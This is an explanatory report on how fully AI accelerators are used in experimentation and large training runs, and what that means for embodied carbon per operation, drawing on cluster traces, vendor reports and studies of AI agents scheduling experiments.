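Even 100 milliseconds is long compared with the individual routines that run on a GPU, many of which last from a few microseconds to a few milliseconds. Tools that record every routine slow jobs down too much for use across a cluster. The Princeton monitoring used less than 1% of one processor core on each server and produced about 1.5 GB of data per server per day, or roughly 130 GB per day for the whole cluster.

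### Testing public figures

Many published claims about GPU utilisation don't make clear which of these measures they use. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of companies with AI in production reported that their GPUs were idle for half the time or more. The September survey had 102 qualified respondents in all, some of them consultants. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

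The result was stable across the July, August and September surveys. 机器之心's article *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports monthly figures between 77% and 81%, and a combined figure of 79% from 385 respondents. These answers show that the belief is widespread, but they don't measure utilisation. "Idle" could also mean either that a GPU has no job or that it has one but isn't computing.

The 81% is a share of companies, not GPUs, so a company with eight GPUs counts as much as one with 8,000. If the respondents are right, the average time in use across the companies is at most about 60%. It would reach that level only if the 81% used their GPUs exactly half the time and the other 19% used theirs constantly.

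GPUs that are idle half the time have an average utilisation of 50% or less, as the Chinese article assumes. But utilisation can also be that low when GPUs are rarely idle, because they can run well below their peak speed. Most of the training jobs in NVIDIA's comparison had an MFU well below 50% while they were running.

Cast AI, which sells software to cut cloud computing costs, reports a more extreme figure. Its 2026 *State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* puts average GPU utilisation at 5% across the clusters it analysed, which run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software on groups of machines. Measurements from real clusters are better evidence than a survey. But Cast AI took these before the clusters' owners turned on its cost-saving features, and organisations that seek out such a product may waste more than most.

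The same report describes a cluster where letting jobs share GPUs raised "GPU utilisation" from about 100% to between 200% and 300%. No chip can use more than 100% of its capacity, so this must be a different measure, probably the number of GPUs that jobs requested divided by the number provided. A cluster can reach 100% by that measure while its GPUs are almost idle.

Average utilisation also depends on whether it is calculated across clusters or across GPUs. If nine clusters have 10 GPUs each at 1% utilisation and a tenth has 910 GPUs at 41%, the average is 5% across clusters but about 37% across GPUs. Large clusters can be much busier than Cast AI's average, and the best example in its report is a cluster of 136 H200s at 49%.

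Cast AI's (2026) figure of 5% GPU utilisation doesn't necessarily mean that GPUs are idle 95% of the time, although its press release concludes that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing". If the figure measures processor activity, a GPU in use for a quarter of the day, with a fifth of its processors active during that time, would have 5% utilisation. Zhang and Liao cite the 5% figure alongside a review that puts utilisation at companies such as Alibaba and Microsoft between 25% and 50%. Different definitions of utilisation and differences between the fleets could each explain part of that gap.

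### Which measure belongs in the carbon formula

In the formula for embodied carbon per operation, utilisation depends on speed as well as time in use. Allocation rate and duty cycle measure only time, so using either would make the carbon per operation look far too low. OFU is suitable if it is averaged over every chip in the fleet, counting hours without a job as zero. An average over running jobs, such as the 25% for NVIDIA's 608 jobs, is too high until the operator multiplies it by the share of the fleet's time that those jobs took up.

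Converting OFU into operations per second also requires knowing the number format. An H100 at 40% OFU performs 396 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 791 TFLOP/s with 8-bit ones. Google avoids this step by counting operations directly.

Utilisation measured as a percentage of peak can rise without the chip doing more work. During the project on 6,144 GB200s, the team sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit numbers alone while looking for faults. Each GPU still did about the same number of operations per second, so the embodied carbon per operation barely changed. But MFU and OFU both rose, because the peak for 16-bit numbers is lower.

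OFU and Google's CCI count padding, repeated calculations and work lost to failures. MFU and goodput are better for measuring the carbon per operation that contributes to the finished model. In the example fleet, ignoring goodput would raise calculated utilisation from 27% to 29% and lower a v5p's calculated embodied carbon from 47 g to 44 g per exaFLOP.

None of these measures shows whether a computation was worth doing. A team can train a model for a month on faulty data, with an MFU of 50% and a goodput of 95%, and then throw the model away. A small experiment with an MFU of 10% might show that the month-long run was unnecessary. Judging either run requires knowing what the researchers learned from it, which isn't in the chip's counters or the scheduler's records. Rewarding teams for high OFU could increase waste, because teams could raise it by recalculating results they had room to store.

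## Why accelerators are under-used during experimentation

Experiments tend to use accelerators less fully than production training, because researchers run many small jobs and keep changing the code between them. The best-known figures are from 2021, when Wu and colleagues at Facebook examined tens of thousands of experimental training workflows and found that most used their GPUs at only 30–50%. The median experiment took 1.5 GPU-days. If it ran at 40% utilisation, a fully used GPU could have done the same work in about 14 hours.

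The 30–50% figure describes workflows rather than GPU-hours, so a few large, efficient experiments could have raised utilisation across the whole cluster above that range. If the figure is a duty cycle, the GPUs used a smaller share of their computing capacity than 30–50%.

Other companies' clusters looked similar. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier production studies that put overall GPU utilisation at 25–52%. One of the first such studies covered Philly, a Microsoft cluster that mostly ran deep learning. According to Sheinberg and colleagues, it attributed low utilisation largely to network limits and to gang scheduling, in which a job on several GPUs can start only when all of them are free. These traces cover whole clusters, and Alibaba's 2020 trace also includes inference, so they are only a rough guide to experimentation.

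### What recent measurements show

Sheinberg and colleagues analysed ten days of readings from Princeton's 319 A100s in autumn 2024, covering 7,399 jobs by 150 users. Half of the jobs averaged less than 5% processor activity, and more than 70% used less than 20% of the GPU's memory. Across the cluster, processor activity averaged 29% and memory use 16%.

The cluster average is much higher than the typical job's because long jobs are busier and take up most of the GPU time. Only 10% of single-GPU jobs averaged more than 50% processor activity, compared with 33% of those that ran for over eight hours. The cluster average is therefore the better figure for amortising embodied carbon, while the per-job figures show how many jobs could share a GPU.

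Wang and colleagues took similar readings for one week on another university cluster, which had 219 V100 and A100 GPUs. Average utilisation was 19.8% for computing and 18.5% for memory. Short exploratory jobs made up 62% of submissions but used only 11% of GPU-hours, while jobs longer than four hours used 73%.

Both clusters had long queues despite their low utilisation. At Princeton the median wait was almost two hours for one GPU and two days for several GPUs. In the other cluster, the short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than their median running time.

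University clusters may not represent company fleets. Chemistry and chemical engineering took 61% of the reserved GPU time at Princeton, and computer science took 5%. About 95% of jobs there used a single GPU, whereas jobs in Alibaba's 2025 trace requested 11 on average. Lei and colleagues caution that their academic cluster's average utilisation doesn't represent industry. They add that a specialised company cluster could have worse bottlenecks, because a mixture of jobs can hide a problem that affects only one type of job.

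*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from industry, using a six-month Alibaba trace of jobs from 81 departments on up to 155,410 GPUs. Development jobs, mostly interactive sessions for writing and debugging models, had the lowest GPU, CPU and memory utilisation of any job type. Training jobs had the highest. The trace excludes training the largest models from scratch, which usually runs on separate clusters.

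### Small models on large chips

Many experiments are too small to fill a modern GPU, but most clusters give each job at least one whole GPU. If five jobs each need less than 20% of the memory and 5% of the processors, they could run together on one GPU instead of occupying five.

NVIDIA offers two main ways to share a GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once and divides the processors flexibly, but one program can slow another. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the chip into fixed-size partitions. This separates the programs better, but a job can't use idle capacity in another partition.

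Sharing a GPU slows each job but can raise the total amount of work done. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents use GPUs for research, ran two pairs of small model evaluations on shared GPUs. Each job ran at 82–89% of the speed it had alone, so each pair did roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as much work as a single job would have done in the same time.

The slowdown depends on which resources the two jobs need. In the 219-GPU cluster, 41% of the pairs of jobs running at the same time had complementary needs, such as when one used a lot of computing and little memory and the other did the reverse. Wang and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts how much two jobs would slow each other and pairs them only if the slowdown is acceptable. If a pair slows down more than predicted, it stops the lower-priority job.

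They tested it by replaying recorded jobs in a simulator. Average GPU utilisation was 40% when jobs ran in order of arrival without sharing, 55% with an earlier sharing scheduler called Lucid, and 71% with the new one. Average running time, excluding queueing time, stayed at about 3.3 hours, so sharing slowed jobs very little in the simulation. Part of the gain came from more flexible quotas. The 40% baseline was also twice the utilisation measured in the real cluster, so the improvement may not carry over.

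Alibaba's experience suggests that sharing GPUs between jobs has become less practical. In its 2020 trace, 81% of tasks requested a fraction of a GPU, and these requests made up 45% of the GPU capacity requested. In the 2025 trace, the figures were 15% and 2%. Li and colleagues say this is because jobs that share a GPU interfere with each other, and generative models take up too much memory to leave room for a second job.

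Memory use varies widely across other company clusters. *Harvest* (2026), a study of spare GPU memory, cites average use of 42% at ByteDance, which rose to 48% after the company let jobs share GPUs. In Kalos, a cluster for developing large language models, half of the GPUs used more than 75% of their memory. Sharing therefore suits small experiments much better than work on large language models.

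### Waiting for data and for people

A GPU can also be idle because its next batch of data isn't ready. This was the likely cause of nearly half the pauses that Lei and colleagues recorded within running programs.

In one test by Pakhomov and colleagues, an AI agent had to filter a dataset in several ways on ordinary processors and then train models on the results, using four simulated GPUs. In three attempts it ran the same 16 training jobs. The fastest attempt took 1.74 hours (6.9 GPU-hours) and the slowest took 3.68 hours (14.7 GPU-hours). In the slowest, the agent used only one filtering process for each version of the data, which left all four GPUs idle for two hours.

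Engineers can avoid such gaps by preparing data on more CPUs, or before they reserve the GPUs. But CPUs on GPU servers can be scarce too. Alibaba tried to use spare CPUs by placing jobs that need no GPU on its GPU servers. This lowered the utilisation of the GPUs, which are more expensive. Median GPU activity in training jobs was 10% lower on servers where the added jobs used most of the occupied CPU cores than on other servers.

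GPUs spend more time idle waiting for people than waiting for data. A researcher may open a notebook, an interactive page for writing and running code, and reserve a GPU for as long as the notebook stays open. The GPU is then idle while the researcher reads results, fixes a bug or goes home. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that GPUs reserved for such sessions were idle more than 81% of the time. About three-quarters of sessions used their GPUs at most 5% of the time, and nearly 70% of GPUs were idle for the whole session.

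*NotebookOS* describes a platform that provides GPUs on demand instead of for the whole session. This can delay the researcher's next code run, because a GPU has to be free and the model has to be loaded onto it. An operator can also close idle sessions, but this can destroy unsaved results. Li and colleagues found that 99.6% of Alibaba's development jobs had high priority, which protects them from sudden termination.

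To raise GPU utilisation, Alibaba pays users to give up their GPUs temporarily. A user can put a high-priority task on standby, which replaces its main program with a sleep command but keeps its software environment ready. A low-priority job then uses the GPU. When the owner wants the GPU back, the low-priority job has 60 seconds to save its work and release it, which takes 13 seconds on average. Low-priority jobs used about 90% of the GPU-hours that users offered this way. Much of this capacity was held in reserve for peaks in customer traffic, but the method could also suit researchers who know when they will be away.

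Closing sessions that never use their GPUs would save less. At Princeton, jobs whose GPUs stayed idle from start to finish took 2.8% of reserved GPU time. Most of that time came from jobs longer than eight hours, so ending idle jobs after two hours would recover much of it without affecting short pauses.

Jobs that hold GPUs but never start computing are another source of waste. In Zhang and Liao's replay of Alibaba's data, giving priority to the jobs most likely to start reduced the share of GPUs held this way from 43.6% to 27.2%. Zhang and Liao assumed that a job that failed in reality would fail whenever it was admitted. Their method also makes jobs that seem unlikely to start wait longer, including some that would have worked.

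### Quotas, packing and job lengths

Many clusters give each research group a fixed quota of GPUs. In the 219-GPU cluster, 12 groups had monthly quotas, but their demand changed from hour to hour. A group would submit many jobs during the day and use up its quota, so its remaining jobs had to wait even if another group's GPUs were free. At night much of the quota was idle.

Basic queueing theory shows why separate quotas cause such long waits. If jobs arrive at random for a single GPU and vary randomly in length, the average wait, measured in average job lengths, is

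a ÷ (1 − a),

where a is the share of time in which the GPU has a job. The table compares ten groups with one GPU each and the same ten GPUs in a shared pool.

| Share of time with a job | Average wait, separate GPUs (job lengths) | Average wait, shared pool of ten (job lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.6 |

With half-hour jobs at 90% occupancy, the average wait is four and a half hours for separate GPUs and about 20 minutes for the pool. Real jobs arrive in bursts, mostly during the day, so waits are usually longer in practice.

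Flexible quotas let groups borrow one another's idle GPUs. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, each group keeps a guaranteed share, and the scheduler can stop jobs on borrowed GPUs when the owner needs the GPUs back. In a replay of the cluster's jobs, the average wait fell from 74 minutes to 19, and groups received all the GPUs they wanted within their entitlement, up from 75% in reality. In a simulation of another cluster, when guaranteed demand exceeded capacity, waits roughly doubled for borrowing jobs but rose by only 14% for guaranteed ones.

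Even without quotas, GPUs can sit idle because they are scattered across servers. A job that needs a whole eight-GPU server can't start if each server has only a few free GPUs. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) examines this problem in a 90-minute window of a cluster trace. Most of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 completely empty servers. The existing schedulers left only 20 to 30 empty and kept large jobs waiting for the whole window, even though the cluster nearly always had more idle GPUs in total than the next job required. A scheduler that packed jobs closely and moved some of them reduced the blocked time to about ten minutes.

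Alibaba also empties more servers by moving running jobs. In a two-month replay, this reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20%. The gain is limited because users have marked 40% of tasks as too important to move. Some GPUs are also unavailable because other jobs have taken all the CPU cores on the same server. A job requesting eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores could not use 28% of the idle GPUs in the fleet, compared with 5% for a job requesting one GPU and eight cores.

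Schedulers also need to know how long jobs will last. They can start a short job in the gap before a large one only if they expect it to finish in time. On a Princeton cluster, only about 20% of the running times that users requested were within a factor of two of the actual time. When users request too much time, the scheduler may not place a job in a gap where it would have fitted. If they request too little, the scheduler can end the job early, losing any work since its last checkpoint. About 34% of the cluster's jobs reached their time limit, although some users had planned for this by saving their progress or working interactively.

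Software can often make better estimates because researchers tend to run similar jobs repeatedly. In the 219-GPU cluster, 78% of users regularly submitted jobs of similar length and type. Wang and colleagues' predictions for a public trace were wrong by 32% on average, compared with 69% for Lucid's. Without the predictions, waits in the simulation were 18% longer. Predictions are much less accurate for new users, and a novel experiment is hard to predict from old ones.

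### Stopping weak experiments early

An experiment can keep a GPU busy long after its result is clear. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a finding from Microsoft's Philly cluster that successful jobs spent an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest training loss, a measure of a model's error. Researchers could not have saved all of this time, because they learn the lowest loss only when a job finishes, and a small late improvement may matter.

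Experiments are easier to stop when researchers decide in advance what would settle the question. One of Pakhomov and colleagues' tasks is to choose among nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. To pass, an optimizer must be fast enough and reach a lower loss than the existing one. The files list 50 training runs totalling 70.6 GPU-hours. Eight of the nine optimizers fail within about half an hour of their first run, so settling the question takes only 15.4 GPU-hours.

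Stopping early saves computing without necessarily raising utilisation. With no special instructions, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 50 runs in 19 hours and kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time. A careful schedule takes four hours. The 19-hour version would have high utilisation and low embodied carbon per operation, but more than three-quarters of its computing did not affect the answer.

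Researchers who stop experiments early risk rejecting a method that starts slowly but does well later. Checking noisy results repeatedly also makes a lucky early lead more likely to mislead them, so a sound plan sets the number of checks and the standard of evidence beforehand. In another task, which compared three optimizers at 95% confidence, such a plan ended the experiment after 24 of the 49 available runs.

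### The value of spare capacity

It is worth keeping some accelerators idle so that researchers get results quickly. The pool of ten GPUs does 10% more work at 99% occupancy than at 90%, but the average wait rises from 0.7 to 9.6 job lengths. For half-hour jobs, the wait rises from 20 minutes to nearly five hours.

An idle GPU hour costs little compared with an hour of a researcher's time. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100 in 2024, and Pakhomov and colleagues use $6.88. Keeping one GPU free can cover its cost if it saves a researcher even a few minutes of waiting each hour. The benefit is smaller when researchers have other work to do while they wait, or can leave jobs to run overnight. An idle H100 with 600 kg of embodied carbon accounts for roughly 50 to 70 g CO2e an hour, including emissions from its electricity at Google's average location-based carbon intensity.

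This argument doesn't justify the low utilisation in the two university clusters, because their users also had long waits. The GPUs were barely used, but nobody else could use them because they were reserved. Alibaba's cluster comes closer to having useful spare capacity. High-priority jobs held 68% of its GPUs on average, and 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds. Low-priority jobs, mostly batch inference, used some of the rest and raised the allocation rate to 93%. A cluster can therefore keep capacity available for urgent experiments without leaving it idle, as long as it has enough work that can stop at short notice.

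### How much computing goes to experiments

Experimentation took only about 10% of Facebook's AI power capacity when Wu and colleagues wrote, so low utilisation there had a limited effect on the company's total. Experimentation takes a much larger share at companies that develop language models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion was about two-thirds of the company's total spending on computing, including inference. It is an upper limit for spending on experiments, because it also covers synthetic data and unreleased models.

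The $5 billion figure depends partly on an assumption. Press reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall from 10% to about 8%, so the main conclusion would hold.

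Morrison and colleagues measured GPU-hours directly for Olmo 3 and found that development took 82% of the total, excluding synthetic data. Electricity for development emitted 2,757 tonnes of CO2e, compared with 647 tonnes for the final runs. In an earlier project that concentrated on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, development's share was about 50%. The share was higher for Olmo 3 because each later stage needed its own experiments. Development made up 68.5% of pretraining GPU-hours and more than 91% for every stage after the base model was complete.

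Development used 82.2% of the GPU-hours but 80.9% of the GPUs' energy, so its GPUs drew about 8% less power on average than those in the final runs. Such a small difference suggests that most of the development GPUs were far busier than a typical university GPU, although power is a poor measure of useful work. Denain and Wu expect experiments to have lower utilisation than final runs, but they don't measure the difference.

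### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents now run many experiments, writing the code, starting the jobs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. An agent can work through the night, which removes one of the main reasons GPUs are idle in an interactive session.

The best evidence from real GPUs comes from *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had eight GPUs each and 104 hours to improve a small language model. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available time, and reported GPU utilisation was about 75%. GPUs were idle while waiting for an agent for less than 1% of GPU time. The system runs jobs in the background and sends each result to the agent as soon as it arrives, so an agent can run several experiments at once. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a similar system, in which an ordinary program assigns each freed GPU to the next experiment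 in a queue.

The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the 20–30% in the university clusters, because a GPU's own utilisation reading is a coarser measure than processor activity. The 75% figure also comes from one project that had plenty of work to do and software designed to keep the GPUs supplied.

Pakhomov and colleagues found much more waste when agents had no such help. They gave eight AI models nine research tasks on simulated GPUs, which replayed the timing and results of real training runs. Across 148 attempts, 52% of GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. These shares varied greatly between tasks.

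| Task | Needed work | Unneeded work | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter data and train on the results | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Fill in a results table, using eight GPUs | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Compare three optimizers at 95% confidence | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Choose among nine optimizers | 22% | 69% | 9% |

These percentages probably overstate the waste in ordinary research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents wasted time and simple remedies didn't solve the problem. On the results table, much of the idle time came from one 8.1-hour evaluation that the agents often started late, leaving the other GPUs idle at the end. Like the users at Princeton, the agents had trouble judging how long a job would take.

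Telling two of the models to keep every GPU busy cut the time that a GPU stood idle while a job was ready to run from 5.9% to 0.5%, but raised unneeded work from 21% to 26%. These models were also told to finish all runs, and on the task with nine optimizers every attempt launched at least 49 of the 50.

A more effective remedy was to have the agent write a plan before starting any jobs. The plan listed the purpose of each job and the result that could rule out each option with the least computing. A program then ran the jobs in a suitable order and stopped those that were no longer needed. Across five models, this removed 82% of the extra time agents had taken compared with a careful schedule. For the three Claude models, a typical attempt cost between $0.17 and $15 in AI usage and saved up to 57 GPU-hours. The plan worked less well when an agent misjudged the longest job or failed to specify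 when it had enough evidence to stop.

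## Why large training runs fall short of peak performance

A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, so it avoids most of the idle time common in experimentation. But even when every chip is in use, the cluster usually does less than half the arithmetic that its peak speed would allow. Most of the shortfall occurs within each training step, while chips are moving data or waiting for one another.

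### Inside one training step

In a training step, the program runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error, and updates them. A long run repeats this many thousands of times, so a small delay in each step adds up. The table shows a hypothetical step that lasts 10 seconds. Its arithmetic would take 4 seconds at peak speed, so its MFU is 40%.

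| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | 5.4 |
| Simple operations limited by memory | 1.2 |
| Communication that doesn't overlap with arithmetic | 1.3 |
| Waiting for the slowest chip | 0.6 |
| Gaps in pipelined work | 1.5 |

The matrix arithmetic takes longer than 4 seconds because heavy work forces a chip to lower its clock speed. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a long matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock averaged 74% of the matrix units' maximum. At that speed, arithmetic that would take 4 seconds at the maximum takes 5.4 seconds.

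Memory speed keeps some operations below peak performance. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Ironwood TPU can perform 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second but move only 7.37 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. To reach its peak, it has to perform at least 313 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, which gives at most n ÷ 3 operations per byte. Matrices with fewer than about 940 rows therefore can't keep Ironwood at its peak. Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes moved, which limits Ironwood to about 0.05% of its peak speed. Training includes many simple operations like this, which add almost nothing to the operation count but still take time.

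Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips also have to exchange partial results. Ironwood's six links to other chips carry 600 GB per second in each direction, about a twelfth of its memory speed, and connections between separate TPU pods are slower. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes two ways to limit the delay. Google split each copy of the model among chips in the same pod, so that different pods only had to combine their updates. Its software also overlapped communication with arithmetic as much as possible, since only the communication that doesn't overlap lengthens the step.

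Every chip needs the combined update before it can start the next step, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. If each server has a 0.1% chance of a delay in any step, delays affect about 1% of steps in a run on 10 servers but 63% in a run on 1,000.

Pipelining causes another kind of wait. Engineers often divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work like stages on an assembly line, and the program feeds each batch through in small pieces. Later stages have nothing to do until the first piece reaches them, and there is a similar gap at the end of the step. With p stages and m pieces, each stage is idle for this share of the time:

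(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

With eight pipeline stages and a batch cut into 40 pieces, each chip is idle for 15% of the step, or 1.5 seconds out of 10. Cutting the batch into more pieces shortens the idle time, but it also makes the matrices smaller, so each chip works less efficiently.

Duty cycle hides most of these losses, because a GPU that is waiting for another chip is often still running a communication routine.

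### Published MFU figures

Pedersen and colleagues describe NVIDIA's review of its own clusters, in which training model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) averaged about 20% over two weeks among the minority of workloads with MFU data. They consider 35–50% healthy. At 20% MFU, each operation has 1.75 to 2.5 times as much embodied carbon as it would in that range.

Low utilisation can have a trivial cause. In a run training a model for robots on 256 H100s, a low OFU (NVIDIA's estimate of utilisation from the chips' counters) pointed to a problem. The counters couldn't identify the cause, so the engineers had to record a detailed trace of the program. They found that somebody had added a debugging setting to the team's shared code, which made the program check every exchange between GPUs by sending extra messages through the servers' CPUs. These checks left the matrix units idle for most of each step.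 When the team removed the setting, OFU rose 2.5-fold.

Developers tend to report higher figures for individual models. In 2022, Google reported an MFU of 46% for its language model PaLM, and in 2024 Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model. Companies tune these flagship runs carefully, whereas NVIDIA's fleet figures include ordinary research jobs.

The lowest widely repeated figure is 11%, for Elon Musk's company xAI. It comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which cites a person who saw the data in a company memo. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, published in spring 2026, described the same memo but gave no percentage. It reported that xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, called the training performance of the company's computers "embarrassingly low" in the memo. A researcher at a rival company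 told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, but that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%.

The two accounts of the memo support each other, so xAI's utilisation was probably poor, but the exact figure depends on one anonymous source. It is also unclear which jobs or number format the figure refers to. If the 11% is relative to the chips' 8-bit peak, it is equivalent to 22% of their 16-bit peak.

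Communication between data centres may have been part of the problem. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which had bought xAI, ran into delays and mismatched chips when connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its others. SpaceX then rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

| Run or fleet | Hardware | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
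| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | Google |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | Meta |
| 49 NVIDIA research jobs, 2025 | 1,024 H100s each | 35% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| 33 NVIDIA research jobs, 2025 | 2,944 H100s each | 24% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| 9 NVIDIA research jobs, 2025 | 5,888 H100s each | 14% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Image and video model | 256 GB200s | 26% | Pedersen and colleagues |
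| NVIDIA fleet review | Several clusters | about 20% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| xAI, spring 2026 | About 500,000 GPUs in the fleet | about 11% | The Information |

In NVIDIA's comparison, jobs on 512 GPUs averaged 24% MFU, the same as those on 2,944. Because of this, and because the jobs trained different models, we can't conclude from the comparison that MFU always falls as jobs grow. But large jobs count for more in a carbon calculation because they use more chips. Weighting all 608 jobs by their number of GPUs lowers the average MFU from 25% to about 23%.

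### Why 100% MFU is not a sensible goal

No real training run can reach 100% MFU, because the GPUs would have to perform necessary matrix arithmetic at maximum clock speed in every cycle. Even programs that only multiply matrices fall well short. When Pedersen and colleagues ran 16-bit multiplications on a GB200 for 50 minutes, OFU was about 55%.

Faster number formats make a high MFU harder to reach. Suppose engineers switch the 10-second step to a format with twice the peak speed, but only the matrix arithmetic gets faster. That arithmetic now takes 2.7 seconds instead of 5.4, which shortens the step to 7.3 seconds. At the new peak, the necessary arithmetic would take 2 seconds, so MFU falls from 40% to 27%. Yet the cluster completes 37% more steps per hour, and the embodied carbon of each step falls by 27%.

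Number formats with fewer bits also speed up matrix multiplication by less than they theoretically could. The table shows measured speeds for large matrices on a GB200, relative to TF32, an older and slower format.

| Format | Peak speed | Measured speed | Measured as a share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 1.78 | 89% |
| 8-bit | 4 | 3.27 | 82% |
| 4-bit | 8 | 6.10 | 76% |

Part of the loss comes from the extra scaling factors that the 8-bit and 4-bit formats need to represent both large and small values. The 4-bit multiplications are still by far the fastest, although they reach the smallest share of their peak performance.

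A mixture-of-experts model often has a lower MFU than a model that uses all its parameters for every piece of text, because it requires more communication and uses smaller matrices. But if it needs a third of the arithmetic to reach the same quality, it can run at half the MFU and still finish in two-thirds of the time. Choosing the model with the higher MFU would then make training slower. MFU is most useful for finding faults and comparing similar runs in the same format.

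### Failures, checkpoints and restarts

A run also loses progress when hardware fails. The share of time lost this way is roughly

C ÷ T + T ÷ (2M) + R ÷ M,

where C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T is the time between checkpoints, M is the average time between failures and R is the time it takes to restart. The middle term is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints.

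If a job uses 10,000 chips and each causes a failure once every five years, the job stops about every 4.4 hours. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the best interval between checkpoints is about 23 minutes, and the job loses 12.5% of its time. With 20,000 chips, failures are twice as frequent and the loss rises to about 20%, even with more frequent checkpoints.

Google avoided much of this loss when it trained Gemini 1.0. It kept spare copies of the model's state in the memory of other chips, so a job could recover from an intact copy rather than from a periodic checkpoint in storage. According to *Gemini*, goodput for the largest training job rose from 85% to 97%.

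Gemini 2.5 trained on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p accelerators in more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that after a failure, training continued on fewer chips at about 97% of normal speed while the faulty group recovered. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the previous method. At three interruptions an hour, ten-minute delays would have taken up half the training time.

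Jouppi and colleagues put Gemini 2.5's goodput at 93%, based on the 93.4% of the time that its chips were computing. About 4.5% of the steps the chips computed were replays or steps that engineers later undid while debugging the model. Gemini 1.0's goodput of 97% counts only useful new steps. By that definition, Gemini 2.5's goodput was about 89%.

Some faults corrupt results without stopping the job. Google's software repeated any step with suspicious readings and compared the two results to find the faulty chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware errors. These checks take little time compared with the many hours it could previously take to find a bad machine.

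Other companies' figures are less detailed. In *What Comes Next*, the cloud company CoreWeave reports goodput of up to 96% on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, but describes this as an upper bound.

NVIDIA gives a less favourable estimate for a 100 MW data centre. Cooling and other facility needs take 20 MW, losses at the racks take 10 MW, and failures, restarts and checkpointing make another 10 MW unavailable, so 60 MW is left for AI work. The estimate drew attention in October 2026, when Cawley (2026) reported it in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. NVIDIA's 10% figure for failures had already appeared in May in *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides published by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator.

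The 10 MW is a seventh of the 70 MW that would otherwise be available for AI work. If training lost the same share of time, goodput would be about 86%, close to Google's level before Gemini. But NVIDIA calls the budget "representative" and doesn't explain how it got the figure, so Google's results are better evidence of what a well-run training job loses.

Improving MFU usually offers larger gains than improving goodput. Raising goodput from 93% to 100% would add 7.5% to a run's useful work, while raising MFU from 20% to 35% would add 75%.

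### How optical switches reduce idle time

Google also reduces idle time by the way it connects its TPUs. In older pods, up to the TPU v3, fixed cables joined each chip to its neighbours. A job that needed 128 chips could start only if 128 adjacent chips were free, even if many more were free elsewhere in the pod.

Since the TPU v4, Google has grouped chips into racks of 64 and connected the racks through optical switches. The switches contain tiny mirrors that direct light from one fibre to another, so moving the mirrors changes which racks are directly connected. Software can rearrange a pod's connections in about ten seconds. A 128-chip job can use any two free racks, however far apart they are.

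The switches also let a spare rack replace a failed one. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the main source of trouble is the ordinary host servers, each of which controls four TPUs. A job on 2,048 chips depends on 512 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time, all 512 work at once only 60% of the time, so a fixed set of chips would often be unusable. A full Ironwood pod has 144 racks, and four such jobs need 128 of them, leaving 16 spare. At the same host reliability, only two or three racks would have a failed host at any moment.

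Goodput figures for individual jobs don't count this spare capacity. If four jobs each had a goodput of 97% and the 16 spare racks were idle, goodput across the whole pod would be 86%. Smaller jobs can use the spare racks if they can stop when a large job needs a replacement.

### Chips waiting for installation or power

Some accelerators are idle because they aren't in service yet. Google couldn't use a TPU v3 pod until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables, so one late component held up the whole pod. With optical switches, each rack can start work as soon as its own 64 chips and cables are ready. If 64 racks arrived one per day, waiting for the last would delay the average rack by about a month.

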